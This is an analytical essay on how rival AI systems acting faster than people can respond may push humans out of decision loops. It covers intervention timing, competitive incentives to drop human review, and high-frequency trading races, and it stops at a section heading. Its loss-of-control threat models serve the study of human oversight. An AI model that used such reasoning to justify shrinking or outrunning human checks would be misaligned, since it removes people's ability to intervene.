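# Machine-speed competition among AI systems and the exclusion of human decision-makers

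## The claim and its terms

In machine-speed competition, rival AI systems act and react to one another too fast for a person to follow and answer each step. The worry is that people could lose the ability to intervene even if no single system becomes dominant and each does more or less what its owner built it to do. The rivals could be different banks' trading programs, software that attacks and defends computer networks, or the weapons of two hostile states. They could also be AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one.

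People tend to express this worry as one thought, that events will simply move too fast. It is really an argument in five steps:

1. AI systems act faster than people can.
2. Rivals gain an advantage by removing human checks, so they remove them.
3. The systems' reactions to one another produce results that nobody chose.
4. The harm is complete before anyone can stop it.
5. The situation becomes permanent, and people no longer decide.

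A system's speed alone does not determine whether people can stop it from doing harm. They can intervene only if the time they need is shorter than the time available. The time needed is how long people take to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and make the decision take effect. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of the problem to irreversible harm. A program that places thousands of orders a second may do its damage so gradually that people would catch it at a weekly meeting, while a slow process can still do irreversible harm before its owner responds. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a bottle factory running at maximum output, which can bankrupt an owner who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

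The step about rivals concerns delegation, which means handing a machine both a decision and the power to act on it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have competitive advantages over systems that keep humans in the loop. They give this as a reason to expect wide adoption but do not quantify the advantage. It presumably varies a great deal, since a tenth of a second matters far more on a stock exchange than in a planning office.

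Results that nobody chose usually come from a feedback loop, a process in which each system's output becomes another's input, so that a change can amplify itself. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay from April 2015, describes a harmless case in which two Amazon booksellers used programs to price a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other seller's, and the other always set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27 percent each full round. At that rate, a price of $100 would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds, and the textbook passed that price on 18 April 2011. Nobody wanted that price, but nobody had to pay it, and the sellers could correct it whenever they noticed. A feedback loop can also dampen a change, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

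The claim of permanence is much harder to support than the other steps. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to shape the outcomes that matter to them. It does not follow from a single brief crisis, however severe, and the scenarios that connect the two are the most speculative part of the argument.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military lawyers describe a person's place in an automated process by reference to a "loop", roughly the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The vocabulary is old. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a review of artificial intelligence written for NASA in 1965, which recognised only two arrangements, control systems with a human in the loop and control systems without one. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the three-way division for weapons that many later writers use.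 The same division works for any automated system:

- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** no person can approve or stop the action in time.

A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle in front, can be in, on or out of the loop. According to DiNapoli, the system Mitsubishi introduced in 1992 only warned of objects ahead. The driver decided when to slow down and so was in the loop. Many current versions work the throttle and brakes themselves, while the driver watches and can take over, which puts the driver on the loop. If the vehicle in front stops suddenly and the gap closes before the driver's foot can reach the pedal, the driver is out of the loop for that event, despite being awake and having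 full authority over the car and a working brake.

This last case is the one that matters for machine-speed competition, because nobody has to remove the person on purpose. The person can keep the job title, the screen and the stop button while the time available to act shrinks. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human nominally supervised it but the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

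DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop the loop vocabulary. His main complaint is that the label depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and the decision to switch cruise control on, but on the loop if it includes only the management of speed and distance. He sees the same problem with uncrewed aircraft that take general orders from a pilot flying nearby, because it is unclear whether giving the initial order puts the pilot in the loop, on it or outside it. He also objects that the terms set no threshold for how good the human involvement has to be, and that they leave out the people who shaped the system during design and testing.

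These are fair objections to using the loop as a policy standard. They are weaker against using it to ask about speed, as long as the question names a specific action. There is usually a clear answer to whether a person could have stopped a particular missile launch in the time available, but not to whether an air force has a human in the loop. The objection about quality still applies, because a person who has time to approve an action may approve it without really checking.

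These terms also reflect a shift in what military officials say they want. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to make decisions at the "speed of relevance". He added that people would keep the decisions that ethics required them to make. DiNapoli quotes this testimony alongside a remark from Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who doubted that a human could remain in the loop for every autonomous decision. Both statements show pressure to delegate within a large institution, but neither shows that delegation brings an advantage.

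### Observe, orient, decide, act

Military writers usually explain that advantage with a four-stage cycle called OODA (observe, orient, decide, act). A driver sees brake lights (observe), takes them to mean an accident rather than a tap on the pedal (orient), decides to change lanes (decide) and turns the wheel (act). Then the driver looks again, and the cycle repeats. The stages correspond closely to the parts of the time needed.

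The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who developed it from air-to-air combat and spread it through briefings. He was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, but Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* notes that he was still describing a simple sequence in 1989 and drew his sketch of the loop only in the early 1990s. His advice changed less. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd tells commanders to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's cycle, compressing their own time while stretching out the other side's. By the time the adversary has made sense of the situation, it has changed, so he reacts too much or too little to events that look both threatening and confusing.

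The purpose of Boyd's method is to leave the opponent unable to keep up. Boyd assumed that the commanders on at least one side would still understand what was going on. If both sides hand the decision cycle to machines to outpace each other, the commanders on both sides may end up in the position he intended for the enemy.

AI can speed up observing and orienting. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, which human operators might take hours to sift and AI processes in seconds. Saving this time does not by itself remove anyone from the decision, and it may even give a commander more time to think. The problem starts when the adversary has the same tools and the commander has to decide sooner.

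Boyd should not, however, be read as saying that the faster side wins. *Speed versus Quickness*, from Slightly East of New, describes a contest in which a side with an inherently faster loop acts quickly in the wrong direction and loses the initiative to a slower opponent who understands the situation better. On this reading, orientation is by far the most important stage. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) likewise warns that the usual emphasis on speed overlooks limitations. If they are right, the incentive to remove people is strong where reaction time decides the contest but much weaker where judgement does.

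### Where the argument came from

Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, set out the part of the claim about human slowness in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May. He argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. His argument does not depend on the machine being cleverer than its makers. He grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But because the machine works faster than they do, they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. He gives the example of a driver who may hit a wall before being able to react and stop the car.

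He also distinguished two ways of losing control. People may be unable to stop the machine, or they may lack the information to know that they should. He compared the second to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with perfectly good muscles may be unable to stand because they can no longer sense their body's position. When a machine handles data faster than people can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." A working kill switch, which lets a person or an authority shut a system down, solves only the first problem.

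Wiener's article is mainly about people trying to control machines, not about rival machines that provoke each other. He did expect learning machines to help program a future push-button war, and he worried that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

The essay in Defense One, published as governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to debate autonomous weapons, described a military equivalent of the flash crash of 2010, a very fast fall in US share prices involving automated trading. It called this a "flash war", an escalation between automated military systems that happens faster than human commanders can respond. The comparison adds the rivalry that Wiener left out, but it is an analogy from markets to weapons, and the essay's account of a flash war is hypothetical.

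By 2025 the concern had widened from weapons to AI agents in general. The report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation lists seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. One is "destabilising dynamics", the runaway effects that can arise when systems adapt to one another. The report identifies speed as the feature that distinguishes flash crashes from other feedback loops. Trading agents must act much faster than their overseers to compete, which makes it harder for people to react when something goes wrong. The report suggests that this problem may become more common as the number of fast-moving agents grows. This passage does not claim that the loss of control would last. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that research on these dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems, so their expectation about advanced agents is an extrapolation.

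### Two neighbouring claims

Discussions of losing control to AI usually describe one of two other scenarios. Chin (2025) calls them sudden and gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

In the sudden version, a single AI system becomes vastly more capable than people and carries out plans that end in catastrophe. This scenario usually involves misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and it ends with a winner. Machine-speed competition can arise among systems that have limited capabilities and do what their owners intend, and it can end with all of them losing.

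The gradual version involves many AI systems and no decisive moment. Machines do more and more of the work, and people lose their jobs, then their income, and with these their say over how things go. They have years to act, but lack a sufficient reason to give up systems that do the work better, or the bargaining power to insist. In machine-speed competition, people may be too late to stop the systems even if they have every reason and the authority to do so.

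The speed argument overlaps with the argument that people will lose control gradually. Chin classes the 2010 crash as gradual loss of control because, although the market collapsed in minutes, the move to automated high-frequency trading, which competes on reaction times far below one second, took years. That is reasonable, and it points to a weakness in the speed argument. The delegation that makes a fast accident possible is itself slow, and people could in principle halt or reverse it at any point. A fast accident also ends, so the speed argument may need a related argument to explain a permanent loss of control, either that a system uses the confusion to seize control or that people depend on the machines too deeply to switch them off.

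Any of the five steps can fail separately. AI systems may act quickly in fields where harm builds slowly. Rivals may find that a human check puts them at little disadvantage, or agree to keep it. The systems' reactions may cancel out, an automatic pause may stop the damage when no person could, and people may take back control after an accident and change the rules. Because the full claim needs every step, it is less likely than it sounds when someone tells it as a story. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the previous ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time. The first four steps without the fifth would still describe a serious accident. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and a market crash, a network attack and a false alarm at a missile base bear on different steps. Testing should begin by comparing the time people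 need with the time they get, because the rest of the claim depends on that comparison.

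## How much time people have to intervene

Written out in full, the condition for intervening in time is

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time available*

The time available is counted from the first detectable sign of trouble, so detection time includes any time when someone could have seen the problem but had not, such as nights, weekends and hours when nobody is checking the right screen. The last term on the left is the time from the order to stop the process until it stops.

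Adding the four terms assumes that people finish one stage before starting the next, but the stages can overlap, as when a driver grips the wheel while still working out what is on the road. The terms also vary between people and from day to day, so it makes more sense to ask how often people would intervene in time than whether they would.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division. It describes control as a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, any of which can fail while the others work. For example, a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to get in unseen, no matter how fast the guard can run.

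### One operator

A person cannot intervene faster than their reaction time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers corrected for equipment delays. The researchers then subtracted the time each person needed to start a finger movement and estimated that detection alone took about 131 milliseconds. The participants had nothing to understand and almost nothing to decide, because they knew what was coming and the right response was always the same, but they still missed about 3 percent of the targets.

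Research on self-driving cars shows how much time the middle terms add. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver, who may be watching a video, to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It measures the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In an analysis of 520 takeover cases that it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, about twelve times the simple reaction time, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car designed around the average driver will leave them too little time. The time drivers take to get physically ready seems to change little between situations, which suggests that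 most of the variation comes from the conscious part of the task.

A driver who reacts quickly may still react wrongly. Studies described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven, and that they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues likewise report that drivers with little time respond quickly but tend to overreact, while drivers with more time respond more slowly and do better. The time people take to respond therefore depends on the time they have, and when it is short they speed up, presumably partly by acting before they understand the situation. Drivers can also be warned too early, because they may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

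Some cars on the road don't meet the condition. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in which the automated steering reached its limits and the car left its lane. One vehicle alerted the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The average driver needs five or six times as long to take over. A driver who relied on the alert would have been too late, though one who was already watching the road might have noticed the drift without it.

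### A company: the book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how two Amazon sellers' programs drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*. Both sellers were established businesses, with more than 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year. Eisen, a Berkeley biologist whose laboratory wanted a spare copy, kept checking the page after he first saw the price.

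Each seller's pricing rule made some sense on its own. Once a day the first seller, profnath, set its price slightly below its rival's, and some hours later the second, bordeebook, reset its price to a fixed markup over profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer trusted bordeebook's better ratings and ordered a copy, bordeebook would have to buy one from profnath, and the markup would cover the cost. Neither program had a limit on the price it could set.

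Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Prices rise under such rules whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. If bordeebook had used a markup of less than about 0.17 percent, both prices would have fallen.

On the day the laboratory found the listing, the dearer copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The number of rounds from there to the peak is the logarithm of the total increase divided by the logarithm of the increase per round:

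*n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 2,198,177.95) / ln(1.2684) = 2.378 / 0.2378 = 10.0*

The result is almost exactly ten rounds, which is good evidence that neither seller changed the price by hand in that period. At one round a day, this part of the increase took about ten days.

The sellers had much longer than that, though. When profnath reset its price to $106.23 on 19 April, bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. If the earlier climb had started near those prices, the more expensive copy would have passed $1,000 in the ninth round, an odd price for a textbook with used copies on sale from $35.54. Roughly six weeks would have remained before the peak, so an employee who checked the listing once a week would have had about six chances to notice the problem.

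If the same two rules had run at one round per second, the price would have risen from $2.2 million to its peak of $23.7 million in ten seconds, and from $1,000 to that peak in 42 seconds. A clerk who was already looking at the listing and was allowed to change it might have intervened in time, but one who had to phone the owner first would not have. At one round per millisecond, the climb from $134.97 to the peak would have taken 51 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time people in the reaction test needed to press a button.

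In the fast version, nobody has enough time to intervene. The sellers in the slow version had ample time, and the damage was reversible, but the problem went undetected for weeks because nobody was watching. Slower programs would not have helped these sellers, whereas a price ceiling would have stopped both versions.

Two booksellers with neglected software are weak evidence about companies in general. A firm with staff on call would presumably notice a problem sooner, but it may not have the information to understand it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company using an AI system is closest to what the system is doing and can suspend it, but the supplier of the underlying model holds much of the information needed to explain its behaviour. When several suppliers' systems interact, as they would in machine-speed competition, the information needed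 to reconstruct an accident is spread across those suppliers.

### A government

Governments take far longer when they have to make new rules. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. Its obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, about seven years after the proposal. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the latest postponement largely to late technical standards. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and they are due in the last quarter of 2026. Lawmakers finished the Act's text before companies began to use AI agents widely, so the rules fit agents poorly in several places.

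In an emergency, officials can use existing legal powers much faster than a government can pass a new law. The AI Act lets authorities order a provider to withdraw a system from the market or restrict access to it. The delay then depends on how soon officials learn of the problem, whether they can understand it, and who has to agree before they act.

Even these steps can take days or weeks. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, a company has five business days to hand over its safety framework after confirming it, and if it acts in good faith, it may deliver the report on a particular model up to 15 business days late. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, short of its target of 140 and of the 200 that the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted for the Act as a whole. The office depends on national authorities for coercive measures inside a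 member state, and several of those authorities were still being set up. These arrangements are ordinary for product regulation and would work for a harm that builds over months. They are of little use against a harm that is over in an afternoon, when a government can contribute only what it has arranged beforehand.

### Trading programs and language-model agents

How much time people have to intervene depends on the kind of machine. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that high-frequency trading programs respond to market signals in fractions of a second. Each response is a small, fixed calculation, so the programs can trade too quickly for a person to check one trade before the next.

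An AI agent built on a language model, which generates text piece by piece, is much slower. For each action, it has to generate its reasoning and an instruction, send the instruction to other software, then wait for the result and process it. This usually takes seconds, but it can take minutes if the reasoning is long or the other software is slow. A driver needs roughly as long to take over control of a car. Based on reaction time alone, one attentive person could keep up with one such agent.

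Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that autonomous AI systems "can make thousands of decisions in an instant" and that real-time human oversight will often be impossible. This fairly describes trading programs. A single language-model agent does not make decisions that fast, and the claim is plausible for such agents only when many work at once. Their advantage over people comes mostly from running in parallel copies and working without breaks.

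A large number of agents can overwhelm human reviewers even if no single action gets faster. Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds and a reviewer needs ten seconds to check it. One reviewer can then follow three agents. A thousand agents take about 33 actions a second, which would occupy more than 330 reviewers at any moment, or about a thousand people in three shifts. Chin and colleagues describe a human equivalent, a company that can handle one complaint well but misses the legal deadline when 1,000 arrive together.

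Running more copies of an agent shortens the time people have to intervene only for some kinds of harm. If a harm consists of 1,000 separate actions, such as messages to 1,000 people, one agent in this example needs more than eight hours, while a thousand agents need 30 seconds. If each action depends on the result of the one before, people still have more than eight hours, however many copies are running. Most real tasks probably fall somewhere between the two. Whether people could stop a group of agents therefore depends on how far the work can be divided, as well as on how many agents there are.

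Because agents work without breaks, people mainly take longer to notice a problem. If an office is empty from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, a single agent working at the same pace takes 7,680 actions in those 64 hours. The booksellers had the same problem, but less happened while nobody was looking.

An agent can also fail slowly, where people can see it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Anthropic in June 2025, in which the company's AI model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. People in the office could have stepped in on any day that month. The loss was trivial and had nothing to do with how fast the model produced text.

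People could have less time to intervene where AI agents deal mainly with one another. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which people's AI assistants bargain with each other at an ever higher pace to get their users better deals. This forecast is based on an analogy with trading and assumes that faster bargaining produces better deals, which might not be true of many negotiations, such as those over salary.

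### When earlier warning does not help

A better alarm can shorten only the time needed to detect a problem, which is often not the longest step in intervening. For example, a firm might need ten minutes to detect a fault in its AI agents, three hours to find the cause, an hour to reach a manager who may switch them off, and ten minutes to do it, for a total of four hours and twenty minutes. If the harm becomes irreversible after two hours, an instant alarm would save ten minutes and the firm would still be more than two hours late.

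Better sensors can also lengthen the time available by picking up signs that nobody could have detected before. But early signs tend to be harder to interpret. In March 2018, in a case Chin and colleagues mention briefly, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, about twice the average takeover time for drivers, so there was in principle time to act. The system didn't use that time because it failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or predict her path.

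Getting authority to act can be the slow step even when everybody understands the problem. The easiest way to shorten it is to decide in advance that the person on duty should stop the system on suspicion and look for the cause afterwards. In the example of the firm, this removes both the three-hour and the one-hour delay, cutting the total to twenty minutes without any change to the alarm or the agents.

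Stopping first also has limits. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that an emergency shutdown triggered by particular events works only if somebody has foreseen those events, which is difficult for agents that operate in new situations. Undoing the damage requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none. They make a similar criticism of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something like it but relies on overseers to understand an agent's behaviour as it happens. The criticism is strongest for large groups of interacting agents, but overseers may well be able to follow a single agent that acts every half minute.

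Designers can also give people more time to respond. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its particular driver will need, add a margin, and ask for help that far in advance. Something similar might work for AI agents that can tell when they are approaching a decision they should not take alone, provided that the decision can wait while the person catches up. A car can slow down to gain a few seconds, but a firm whose agents pause for a human answer, or whose staff stop them on every suspicion, loses business for as long as its rivals' agents keep going.

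## Why competitors remove the human step

As a firm's AI agents get faster, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of each job, so removing the human step brings a larger relative gain in speed. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, of which machines work for 50 and a person reviews the result for 10. The review takes a sixth of the time, and few managers would think it worth removing. Then the firm buys software that does the machine work 100 times faster. The machine work now takes half a minute and the review still takes 10, so the review accounts for 95 percent of the total. If the firm automates the review too, with the same hundredfold gain, the whole job takes 36 seconds.

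For a review of *h* minutes and machine work that originally took *m* minutes, machines that are *k* times faster give

*cycle time = h + m / k*

As the machines improve, *m / k* shrinks toward zero while *h* stays the same. The firm can never finish a job in less than 10 minutes, or work more than six times as fast as it did at the start, however much it spends on machines. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

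| Speed of the machines | Cycle with human review | Share taken by the review | Cycle with automated review | Speed gained by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | 17% | 60 min | none |
| 10 times faster | 15 min | 67% | 6 min | 2.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 min | 95% | 0.6 min | 17.5 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 10.05 min | 99.5% | 0.06 min | 167.5 times |

The reviewer's speed and usefulness are the same in every row. All the pressure to remove the review comes from improvements elsewhere in the cycle, so it can grow without anyone deciding that human review is a bad idea.

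The last column can make the pressure look greater than it is. Removing the person never saves more than 10 minutes, which matters only if a rival can use that time. A firm that drafts contracts for clients who answer the next day loses almost nothing by having a person review them, while a trading firm would lose every trade.

The firm also has options between full review and none. It can hire more reviewers, which lets it handle more jobs at once but does not shorten any single job. Or it can run the automated review on every job and have the software pass one in twenty to a person, which brings the average cycle to 0.6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.1 minutes and keeps most of the speed. The second option is only as safe as the software's choice of which jobs to pass on, and those jobs still take more than 10 minutes each, which is a problem if they are the urgent ones.

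### Two games

How much a side gains by dropping its human check depends on what its rival does. Game theorists rate how good each outcome is for each side with a number called a payoff. In the two games below, two rivals each decide whether to keep the check or remove it. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the check | 3 each | 4 each |
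| Only one removes it | 4 for the remover, 1 for the keeper | 3 for the remover, 1 for the keeper |
| Both remove it | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the human check is the better choice for each side whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps its check, a side gets 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival removes its check, a side gets 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. Both therefore remove it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they had before. Neither has made a mistake, and understanding the danger better would not change what either does.

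The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, each side does best by matching its rival. Keeping the human check earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival keeps its own, and 1 rather than 2 if the rival removes it. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the rivals reach depends on what they expect of each other. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its check, keeping is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and removing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Keeping is better when *p* is above one half, so two sides that both want human checks can still remove them if neither trusts the other to keep its own.

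The remedy depends on whether the competition is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Assuring competitors that their rivals will keep the human step may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each competitor would still gain by removing it, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

### What decides which game it is

One reason firms remove the human check is that others bear part of the cost of accidents. Suppose a firm gains £1 million a year by removing its check, which also adds a 5 percent yearly chance of an accident costing £50 million. The expected cost is £2.5 million a year, so a firm that had to pay all of it would keep the check. If customers and bystanders bear four fifths of the damage, the firm's expected share is only £0.5 million. Removing the check then leaves the firm £0.5 million a year better off on average, but leaves everyone together £1.5 million worse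 off. Making the firm liable for the whole loss would lead it to keep the check without any agreement with its rivals, provided it could pay.

The incentive to remove a human check also depends on how quickly rivals can detect the removal. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can punish the other. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, and each side keeps its check until it discovers that its rival has removed one, then removes its own for good. Two sides that keep their checks can expect 30 points each in total. A side that secretly removes its check earns 4 points a round until the other side finds out and 2 a round afterwards. It can expect 29.4 points if the removal stays hidden for six rounds and 30.4 if it stays hidden for seven, so secret removal is the better choice only if it stays hidden for at least seven rounds. A promise to keep people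 involved is therefore worth more where inspectors, customers or the rival can discover a breach quickly.

A rival's speed partly reveals whether it has kept a human check, since a rival that answers in 36 seconds has not spent 10 minutes on a review. But rivals can learn little this way about a system that nobody has yet used in earnest. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, an essay from September 2026, recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. He imagines that the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carried weapons that would fire automatically on any Soviet ship crossing the line. The threat might have deterred Moscow, but Washington would have struggled to prove that the weapons were really autonomous. It would presumably be just as hard to prove that a human still had to approve each shot. Rivals who cannot prove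 this to one another have to guess, and in a stag hunt, a competitor that guesses its rival has dropped the human check will drop its own.

Finally, competitors have more reason to remove the human step when the prize for moving first is large. If the lone remover in the stag hunt got 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The size of the prize depends on how the contest works. Arriving a second earlier earns nothing if a customer compares offers for a week, but any lead may be worth having if the earliest bid takes everything. Financial exchanges mostly work the second way, which is why the best measurements of a speed race come from them.

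### The measured race in trading

People on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades in the 1990s and early 2000s. Machines have since taken over almost all of this work, and they compete to respond fastest to the same public information.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured one such contest using exchange data from 2005 to 2011. The contest involves two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a day or a minute, but not over a few milliseconds, because they trade in separate markets and news takes time to travel between them. When the futures price jumps, existing offers to sell the fund are briefly out of date. A fast trader can profit from the gap, a practice called arbitrage,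 by buying the fund at the old price and selling the futures at the new one. Meanwhile, the trader who posted the old offer tries to cancel it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on whether the order to buy or the cancellation arrives first.

The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to collect the profit, but it did not reduce the profit itself, as it would be expected to do in most businesses. The total profit available from this one pair of investments remained around $75 million a year. Cramton and colleagues describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma built into the design of the market.

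Trading firms spent heavily to compete on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete. A firm gained by being faster than its competitors, but once they caught up, it had lost that advantage and had already paid for the equipment.

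People were already too slow to compete before this later spending. In 2005 the median opportunity lasted less than half the average human reaction time. The race for speed continued for years afterward, so a contest does not stabilize once people are out of it.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured such races across a whole stock market. Ordinary market data record only the trades and orders that succeed, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and their messages arrived so close together that the later sender could not have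 been reacting to the earlier one.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the nearest loser by a median of 46 microseconds (millionths of a second), and most commonly by 5 to 10. These margins are so small that in about 4 percent of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers caused the first message to arrive to lose. A typical share's races took a total of 0.043 seconds a day, less than a fifth of the time a person needs to press a button once, but accounted for about 22 percent of the day's trading volume.

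The average race was worth about £2, but there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. They estimate that investors' cost of trading would fall by 17 percent if exchanges changed their rules to end the races. Investors pay because the traders who post prices know that faster firms will sometimes trade against their outdated prices, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the loss. The worldwide figure is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks in one country, and the researchers' range runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They do not think ordinary savers need to worry about the cost.

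Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They also accounted for most of the losses, since they were usually racing each other and firms without the latest equipment rarely took part. Such a race pushes out slower machines as well as people. It also gives a few firms good reason to defend the existing rules, while the cost is spread thinly across all investors.

Aquilina and colleagues measured only the harmful part of fast trading, so their results do not show that electronic trading was a mistake. They accept that the change from human to electronic trading lowered costs, with most of the fall coming by about the mid-2000s. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, summarises the case of fast traders' defenders, who credit them with making markets more efficient and making it easier to buy and sell. So investors were probably better off with both sides removing the human than with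 both keeping one, contrary to the ranking in the two games. The waste came later, when machines competed with each other on speed.

Trading is also an extreme case, because the exchange gives the whole prize to whichever message it processes first, hundreds of times a day for each large company's stock. A five-microsecond lead is worth nothing without such a rule, and few other contests have one.

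### When being faster does not pay

Even in markets, speed helps some strategies more than others. In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019) simulated an exchange where simple programs traded, and varied how quickly each program acted. Most earlier experiments of this kind gave every program the same number of turns, however long it took to compute its next price.

Being slow was sometimes an advantage. In markets where all the traders used Adaptive-Aggressive, a program that estimates a fair price from past trades, slow sellers earned more than fast ones. Prices tended to settle from above, and a seller who waited saw better bids. Shaver, a much cruder program, only improves on the best current offer by the smallest possible amount. It earned more by being slower than a naive program that offers its best price at once, because it could wait to see that price, but it did better when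 it was faster against a program that learns from the market.

Another result, however, shows that speed can decide the winner. Adaptive-Aggressive clearly beat Shaver when every program got the same number of turns, but it takes 9.5 microseconds to compute a price, 38 percent longer than Shaver's 6.9. When Hanifan and Cartlidge gave the programs turns in proportion to their real speed, Shaver clearly won.

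Human review is also extra thinking that uses up turns, and it adds a far larger delay than 38 percent, so this result gives some reason to doubt that better judgement will protect the slower side. The evidence is limited, because most pairs of programs showed no significant difference at realistic speeds and the simulated market was small and unchanging. The programs' rules also forbade them to trade at a loss, so none faced a ruinous mistake and a careful reviewer would have had little to catch.

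### The argument from less scrupulous rivals

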